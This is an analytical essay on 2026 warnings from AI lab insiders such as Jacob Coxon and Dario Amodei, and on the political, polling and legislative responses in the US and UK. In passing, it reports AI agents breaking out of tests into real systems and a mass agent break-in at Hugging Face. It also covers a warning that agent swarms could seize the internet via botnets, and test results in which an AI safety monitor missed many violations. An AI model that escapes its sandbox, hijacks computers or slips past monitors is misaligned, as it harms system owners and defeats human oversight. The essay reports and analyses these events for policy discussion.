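| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" petition | More than 1,100 lab employees, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist | News coverage | The US began voluntary reviews of new models in August, but a June order had already proposed them |
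| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Coxon, with three colleagues agreeing in public | 169 million views in five days | Statements and draft bills in Congress; Trump rejected a slowdown |

The view counts for Leike and Sharma come from Lichtenberg, and Coxon's from paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a personal blog post.

Lichtenberg writes that people more senior than Coxon had said the same thing at least four times since 2023. This is true of the general message that AI is dangerous, but their specific claims differed a good deal. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", and blamed several connected crises rather than AI alone. The one-sentence statement mentioned extinction but gave no date or probability, which is probably one reason so many people could sign it.

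The "Right to Warn" letter was mainly about whether insiders may speak publicly. OpenAI had told departing staff that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had refused, even though he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later said it would not take anyone's shares.) Silence from former staff before mid-2024 is therefore poor evidence that they had no worries.

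The press also simplified these warnings from the start. When the *New York Times* reported Hinton's departure, he posted that the article implied he had left to criticise Google. He said he had left so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

### The week of Coxon's resignation

On Thursday 3 September, before Coxon had posted anything, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that he cited the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents. The same day, OpenAI released Astra, a model that company president Greg Brockman said might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

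Coxon posted seven messages on X on the evening of Tuesday the 8th. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

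Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for making sure superintelligence does what people want. Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

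By Wednesday the posts had more than 100 million views. According to Common Dreams, Sanders promised to introduce his superintelligence ban soon, and his co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, called the situation an emergency. On Thursday, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence.

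On Saturday the 12th, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), Bloomberg had reported hours earlier that Altman had told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes replies to the essay from two of Amodei's rivals. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".

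Trump rejected the idea the next day. Speaking in Ireland, he blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that wouldn't happen, and said that "whoever wins AI wins". He said the US "could put guardrails" on AI, but on Monday he called efforts to limit it a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", which CBS News also reported.

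On Tuesday the 15th, House Democrats met privately to discuss AI, and Sanders joined Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, in urging the government to slow AI development. In *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, Oliphant (2026) called the pairing perhaps the strangest sight of the week. The two men had already found common ground in opposing data centres.

Sanders had also arranged a private one-hour briefing for senators on Wednesday the 16th. The planned speakers, none of them lab employees, were Hinton, Max Tegmark, who co-founded the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* contrasts this with the Senate's 2023 forums, where executives were prominent, and describes the speakers as having no direct stake in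 the rules. This slightly overstates their independence, because Cotra works at METR, which Amodei had just named as a possible evaluator of the labs.

### Amodei's essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI had been improving much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other is the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei worried that if agents became more capable but stayed as badly aligned, a similar swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

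He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

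Outsiders could check parts of this argument. Researchers had already investigated the break-in, and METR's November assessment later supported the claim about faster progress at Anthropic. The warning about the internet will be harder to check because, if no such attack has happened by September 2027, Amodei could still say that agents had become capable of one, or that better safeguards had prevented it.

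Amodei also thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had "made little sense". He argued that the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he also says that slowing down gives society more time to decide how to use AI, which would have been true in 2023 as well.

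News reports described the essay as a call for a slowdown, while paddo called it "a plan to keep building". Both descriptions are fair, because Amodei wanted capabilities to improve more slowly but wrote that progress would "still seem fast" and that labs wouldn't have to stop training models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". By then, outside evaluators had begun working with Anthropic inside the company.

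### Did Coxon cause the political response?

Sanders announced his planned bill five days before Coxon's post, but Lichtenberg includes it in the political response, which the article calls "immediate and bipartisan". Sanders mentioned the bill again on 9 September while quoting Coxon, so someone who first heard of it then could easily have got the order wrong.

Gold reports that the Senate's bipartisan bill was also already under way, and it addressed a somewhat different danger. Cruz said it would cover "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", whereas Coxon was worried about an AI that escapes human control. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI that week, but it was about the Hugging Face break-in.

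There is better evidence that Coxon made the subject more urgent. Gold writes that Coxon's warning "jolted awake" some lawmakers, and Casar cited the researchers' statements when demanding hearings. But the clearest account of a changed mind involves a warning from Amodei. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan and a Trump ally, said Amodei's warning had convinced him "we must slow down development".

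Amodei's essay came out four days after Coxon resigned, so Coxon may have influenced its timing. Coxon probably had much less effect on Amodei's views, because Anthropic had already called in early June for slowing or suspending development, and Amodei had signed the July petition.

None of this changed the law that month. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but warned against rushing and asked for a meeting between Trump, congressional leaders and the labs. A White House meeting on 29 September included Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

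### Why did this warning spread so far?

Coxon was much less senior than Hinton or Leike, so his rank doesn't explain the size of his audience. His posts had more than 100 million views by 9 September, more than 150 million by the 10th and 169 million by the 13th. Nearly 90% of that total came before Amodei's essay and Trump's reply, so they can't have caused most of the views.

The view counts also exaggerate how many people paid attention, as they did for Matt Shumer's essay. Huamani (2026) says in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, an Associated Press report, that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight", but one person can account for several views, and many people will have scrolled past. The 28-fold difference between Coxon and Leike may partly reflect changes in how X promotes posts.

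It probably helped that this time employees who still worked at Anthropic replied in agreement within hours, because newspapers can present a lone resignation as a private grievance. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found these replies more shocking than the resignation. Senior people had confirmed such concerns before, though. In 2024 Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", and in 2023 three lab chiefs signed a statement about extinction.

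Coxon credits timing. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* quotes him pointing to the summer's security incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. In 2023 Hinton had to ask people to imagine AI escaping control, whereas Coxon could refer to something they had seen on the news. But the July petition followed the first of these incidents even more closely and had over a thousand signatories, and Lichtenberg found no comparable political response to it. The incidents alone therefore don't seem to explain the response to Coxon, though they may have been necessary for it.

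Lichtenberg's preferred explanation is hostility to data centres. Polls suggest American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. This helps explain why politicians were willing to attack AI companies. It explains the views less well, because someone angry about an electricity bill may not care about superintelligence, and opposition was already high when the July petition came out.

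An availability cascade, in which people find a belief more plausible as they hear it repeated, could explain why one message spreads much further than a similar one. In a 2006 experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people download unknown songs in separate online groups, where they could see what others in their group had chosen. One song of middling quality ranked first of 48 in one group and 40th in another. If early luck matters that much for songs, it may matter for posts too. But the cascade explanation is very hard to test, because nobody can rerun September 2026 to see whether Coxon's posts would spread again.

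The wording may also have mattered. In a few short sentences, Coxon warned of extinction, gave a deadline and accused named companies. None of the seven earlier warnings combined all three. This seems to me at least as plausible as the data-centre explanation, and it would also explain why so many people repeated one sentence and ignored the rest.

### Was it marketing, or coordinated?

Some critics argue that talk of doom is a form of advertising, because it implies that the companies' products are extremely powerful. The suspicion was reasonable, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon had tried to prevent it by writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

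He later gave a better reason to believe him. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he says that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested (became his to keep). He therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, and might profit if his warning made the whole industry look more valuable. But he had accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly just before it went public, which was unlikely to raise its share price. He may also gain from his new fame, as he has talked about becoming an independent commentator.

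His reply doesn't apply to the colleagues who agreed with him, because they still worked at Anthropic. But Hubinger's public statement that the company had no plan for its most important safety problem is unlikely to have been marketing.

The evidence for coordination is thin. Coxon gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted, so he had clearly planned the announcement, but with a newspaper rather than his employer. Hubinger, Marks and Benton replied quickly, but colleagues might do that without coordinating when a post is being widely read in their circle. The lab chiefs' agreement on 12 September looks more coordinated, but they had been moving towards that position since the summer and were all reacting to the same security incidents.

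Basu reports a more specific charge from Trump's allies in the technology industry, who saw the warnings as a "cynical ploy" by the leading labs to obtain rules that suited them. David Sacks said OpenAI and Anthropic should slow themselves down. The labs can reply that a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Sacks still has a point, because the only step Anthropic took on its own in September was to admit evaluators, which doesn't in itself slow the company down.

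Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race he wanted to slow. Karpf also doubts that evaluators would stay independent, because they would work beside Anthropic's staff for much lower pay and many would end up applying for jobs there. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have power because the law puts them in the banks. This is a strong objection to relying on voluntary evaluators, though Amodei also asked governments to make them compulsory for other labs.

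OpenAI's behaviour gives some support to the charge of self-interest, though a company can exploit a danger that is real. The Next Web reports that OpenAI was asking Congress for national rules based on requirements it said it already met, while a political committee funded by its president was fighting state regulation.

### From "could" to "more than 10%"

| Source | Claim | Probability | Deadline |
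|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI's builders believe it "could kill us all" | None given | End of the decade |
| Hubinger | AI could kill all humans | Above 10% | Within the next decade |
| Marks | AI developers believe it could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | None given | None given |
| Amodei's essay | A swarm of agents could take over the internet | None given | Six to 12 months |

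Coxon's sentence is about what other people believe, and "could" might mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance. He also doesn't say how many of AI's builders he meant. In another post, which CTech quotes, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". We can't tell from three colleagues at one company what thousands of employees think.

Hubinger gave a number but a later deadline. "By the end of the decade" means about 2030, while "within the next decade" runs until September 2036. Suppose his figure were exactly 10% and the risk stayed constant over the ten years. The chance by the end of 2030, a little over four years away, would be

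1 − 0.9^0.43 ≈ 4.4%

This is only an illustration, because somebody who expects superintelligence soon might put more of the risk in the early years. But the summary at the top of paddo's post says that Hubinger put extinction at over 10% "this decade". That combines his probability with Coxon's deadline and could more than double the risk he described. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) made a similar change in its opening sentence, where all three researchers warn of destruction "this decade".

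Hubinger also included a condition that most headlines were too short to mention. NDTV reports that he thought the risk from present models was low, and was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. A reader who missed this might have concluded that current chatbots had a one-in-ten chance of killing them.

Hubinger's estimate is less unusual than the reaction to it suggests. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents in the AI Impacts survey of published AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. But the survey had no question about the next ten years, so his view is still more alarming than theirs.

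Axios called Coxon a "whistleblower", a word that usually means someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing. But despite his accusation against the companies, Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. According to Gizmodo, he also acknowledged that he wasn't revealing any secrets about what industry leaders believe.

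Newport's headline changed the warning most, turning the employees' fear of an accident into a threat by their company to kill billions of people. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, made a less dramatic change by listing the resignation in its database of AI incidents and hazards. The entry, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), has an AI-generated summary. Anyone who counts the database's entries to measure how often AI causes trouble will include Coxon's opinion along with the break-ins.

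## Do these messages change opinion or policy?

The 169 million views of Jacob Coxon's posts measure attention. They don't show that anybody came to think AI more dangerous, decided that the government should restrict it, or acted on that by signing a petition or voting for a bill. Each step can happen without the next. A voter may read about superintelligence without believing any of it, and a senator who is convinced of the danger may still think that strict rules would help China.

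Experiments show that warnings change some beliefs a little. There is less evidence on whether they change preferences, and researchers have barely studied how officials respond. But several American bills and a British prime minister's speech cite insiders' claims directly.

### An experiment on extinction headlines

Critics often argue that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this between February and June 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the US. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines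 in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would vary.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's answers. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference this large by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

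| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms, if they occur | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
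| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The best evidence for distraction is a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, but it disappeared in Study 3, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one. The 95% interval for Study 3, calculated from the uncorrected p-value of 0.45, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely, though a very small one is possible. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

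These results reflect beliefs that people reported just after reading a few headlines. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI policies and invited people to sign a petition, but the main text of their article gives no results for either. The experiments varied the kind of risk people read about but not how soon it was supposed to arrive, so they can't show whether "by 2027" alarms people more than "by 2047". They also didn't compare a warning from a lab employee with the same warning from a professor.

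Distraction could also occur within institutions, where a survey of individuals would miss it. A committee short of time has to choose between discussing extinction and biased software, even if its members worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this point about agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas leave documented harms less visible. Deborah Raji's complaint about fellows in Congress also concerned institutional distraction, and Hoes and Gilardi's results don't address it.

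Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, think extinction is a poor way to get people involved because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see themselves in the story. They report that concern rises more readily when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health, and that their own message tests support this. This fits with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that immediate harms worry people more. Trippenbach and colleagues also wrote that extinction messages had not produced sustained mobilisation. Ten months later, Coxon's extinction message drew a very large audience, but it is still unclear whether that counts as sustained mobilisation.

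Worrying about AI is also different from wanting a particular remedy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey study, separately measures whether people think AI is a risk, whether they think it needs regulation, and whether they think their country should work with others even if that means giving up some sovereignty. Someone could say yes to the first two and no to the third, and so support safety tests at home but oppose the international limits that Dario Amodei and the July petitioners wanted.

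### What officials think

The most direct evidence comes from *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), a survey of Americans by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and many serving officials. Most expected "AGI-like systems" within a few years and superintelligence soon after. More than half thought the risk of a catastrophic loss of control was at or above the level they would accept.

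These officials sound more like lab leaders than like LEAP's experts, whose median date for AGI that same spring was 2050. Some of the difference must come from the wording, because "AGI-like" is much looser than LEAP's definition. The sample also isn't typical of government, since 93% had worked on AI policy. The survey opened on 30 April, three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and without an earlier round, nobody can tell whether Mythos changed these officials' minds or they had held these views for years.

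One result resembles MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which people one step away from a technology are surer about it than its makers. Seventy percent of respondents said AI already meaningfully increases the risk from biological weapons. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found more agreement among respondents than in conversations with people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience.

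Studies of legislators have mostly not measured their expectations about AI progress. *How new issues become polarized*, by the political scientist Daniel Schiff, used a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states to examine how AI policy becomes partisan, which concerns their preferences. *What Washington says about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used Claude to search for public statements by every member of Congress and GPT-4o to score them. It found that few members had said anything that took AGI seriously, with no clear split between the parties. The author calls the method noisy, and it also misses private beliefs, which can be quite different from public statements. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in September 2026 that he had heard about an existential threat "for years".

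Officials are also forming impressions of AI by using it. A survey in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) found that six in ten policymakers use AI at least daily, and 42% use it for background research on policy. About 30% of Republicans and 23% of Democrats found it helpful in shaping their perspectives. Some of what officials believe about AI may therefore come directly from a lab's product rather than through lobbyists or journalists.

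None of these studies measured whether officials changed their minds after seeing an insider's forecast, and none covers British ministers or civil servants. Claims that the labs have or haven't persuaded governments rest on what politicians say in public and what they do.

### Did opinion move after particular events?

Americans were wary of AI well before the autumn of 2026. In January the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reported that 55% of voters in competitive Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, while 19% were more excited. The institute campaigns for AI rules, and its announcement of the poll quotes Mark Beall, who had warned Congress about bunkers. But YouGov (2026), which doesn't campaign for such rules, found similar wariness a few days before the Mythos announcement, with 54% of Americans choosing "cautious" and 47% "concerned"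 to describe their feelings about advances in AI. Later, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), a Quinnipiac poll found that 91% wanted safety guardrails and 74% didn't trust the leaders of AI companies.

These numbers can't be combined into a trend because the polls asked different questions. YouGov let people choose as many feelings as they liked, while the AI Policy Institute asked voters to weigh concern against excitement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, concludes that nervousness is growing even though most people in most countries still expect AI to do more good than harm. This change is slow and international, and it has no obvious connection to any one resignation.

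LEAP comes closer to a before-and-after measurement because the same people answered the same question in summer 2025 and again from 20 April 2026, 13 days after the Mythos announcement. The public's rating of how important AI will be by 2040 barely changed, which gives no sign that Mythos made a large difference to what ordinary people expect. But the question didn't measure how dangerous people think AI is, and the second survey came months before Coxon resigned.

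Even a well-timed poll can mislead. With 1,099 respondents, YouGov's 54% has a margin of error of about three points, and the margin on the difference between two such polls is about four, so a rise to 58% could be sampling error. If concern had been rising by a point a month for a year, and a poll in mid-October 2026 found it six points higher than in mid-August, two of those points would probably have come anyway. The other four could reflect Coxon's influence, but also Amodei's essay, the security incidents, electricity bills and a midterm campaign in which, as Bernie Sanders told CNN, AI became a major issue.

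A survey that happened to be under way on 8 September would give a much better answer. Researchers could compare people who answered the day before Coxon's posts with people who answered two days after, when little else had changed. Any difference might fade within weeks, so they would need to ask again in November.

### The American bills

Congress passed no frontier AI law in the weeks after Coxon's warning. On 16 September Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, called the window for action before the midterms "essentially shut". The next day Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

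*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December, none of them law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

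The sponsors' words are the best evidence of what they were responding to. Senator Schiff explained his reasons in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), five days after Coxon's posts and nearly three months before he introduced his bill. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors explained theirs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. The table also includes a smaller bill from the summer, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Rep. George Whitesides's office announced in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

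| Bill | Warnings its sponsors cite | Other reasons they give |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | The July petition, by then signed by more than 1,300 lab employees | An AI that broke out of a test in July |
| MONITOR Act | "AI experts and industry executives" | Rogue agents, jobs, energy costs, competition with China |
| SAFE AI Act | A "growing chorus of warnings from experts" | Models hacking other companies, national security |

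Whitesides' office says the monitoring bill "responds directly" to the petition, which is a clear link, but the response is modest. The employees wanted help developing tools to slow AI down, and the bill would have the government measure how much AI research AI systems are doing. The petition may have had more effect on the language of policy. On 4 September, before Coxon or Amodei had said anything, the sponsors of three state AI laws asked the labs in a letter to work together to "pace the frontier" (New York State Assembly, 2026).

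Citing a warning doesn't prove that it changed a politician's mind, since politicians also look for quotations to support what they already want. A bill's provisions can help show what prompted it. A break-in is enough to explain a bill for shutting down dangerous models, and *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes such a bill, which appeared within days of the Hugging Face incident becoming public. The SAFE AI Act would let the government set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which Hashim and colleagues say no earlier bill had done. It is harder to see how hacking or electricity prices would lead to a limit on how fast models may improve. That idea came from people who think AI is speeding up its own development, and most of the evidence that it is doing so is inside the labs.

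The FRONTIER Act relies less on any forecast. The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, with a threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A member of Congress could vote for that without any opinion about AGI. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte), supporters stressed uniform rules and less red tape for small developers.

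Insiders supply draft laws as well as warnings. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws, so Congress was moving away from the company's draft on at least this point.

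Schiff also wrote that AI was disrupting the country "more rapidly than even AI labs themselves believed possible", passing on a claim that doesn't match the record. Lab leaders had mostly predicted slightly faster progress than what happened, and the large economic effects some of them expected haven't arrived.

The administration has moved further than Congress. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement in effect formalises what the administration already does. They also report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In September President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown. He may now take the warnings more seriously, but his officials were already reviewing models before Coxon resigned, and hiring auditors doesn't by itself slow AI development.

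### Burnham's speech

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction. This time the labs' role is on record, because the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) attributes the warning to conversations with the AI Security Institute and lab leaders "over recent days". Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before the hearing. Rishi Sunak also met lab leaders before changing his tone on AI in 2023.

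The institute had also sent Burnham a letter, which the government published. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter's warning that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. Some of the evidence came from the institute's own tests. When the institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to check another model's transcripts for known safety violations, it missed 19% of the violations. It missed 51% when it could also read that model's reasoning.

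The letter relied on the companies for evidence of how fast work inside the labs is being automated. It repeated Anthropic's figure that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, which Dwarkesh Patel had also cited, and OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Burnham spoke to Amodei on the Saturday and the letter is dated the Sunday, so he probably got some of the same evidence twice. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, also gives METR's estimate that models are improving about twice as fast as before. METR is an independent evaluator, but it also relied on internal data.

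Some of the uncertainty disappeared on the way to the public:

| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| The institute's explainer, 30 November | "there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up" |
| The institute's letter, 29 November | "We believe, though remain highly uncertain" that capabilities could outrun oversight |
| Downing Street's summary of Burnham's remarks | "it looks like we could be approaching" the tipping point |
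| Burnham's quoted statement | "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point" |

The explainer is the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which few people who saw the news will have read. Downing Street also said that AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected", which is wrong because the *AI 2027* scenario projected even faster progress.

Other events were pushing Burnham in the same direction. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, probably aided by AI tools, had just shown how exposed the government was. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, he had faced questions in the Commons in September about Evan Hubinger's extinction estimate and about a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. In a letter on the UK Parliament website, a parliamentarian had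 asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face break-in.

The measures Burnham announced reflect both influences. He promised a cabinet committee on AI and said he would use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control. The compact responds to the warning about self-improving AI, but so far it binds nobody. The only bill in the announcement would tighten cybersecurity rules for services such as health, energy and water, which Britain would have reason to do even if AI stopped improving.
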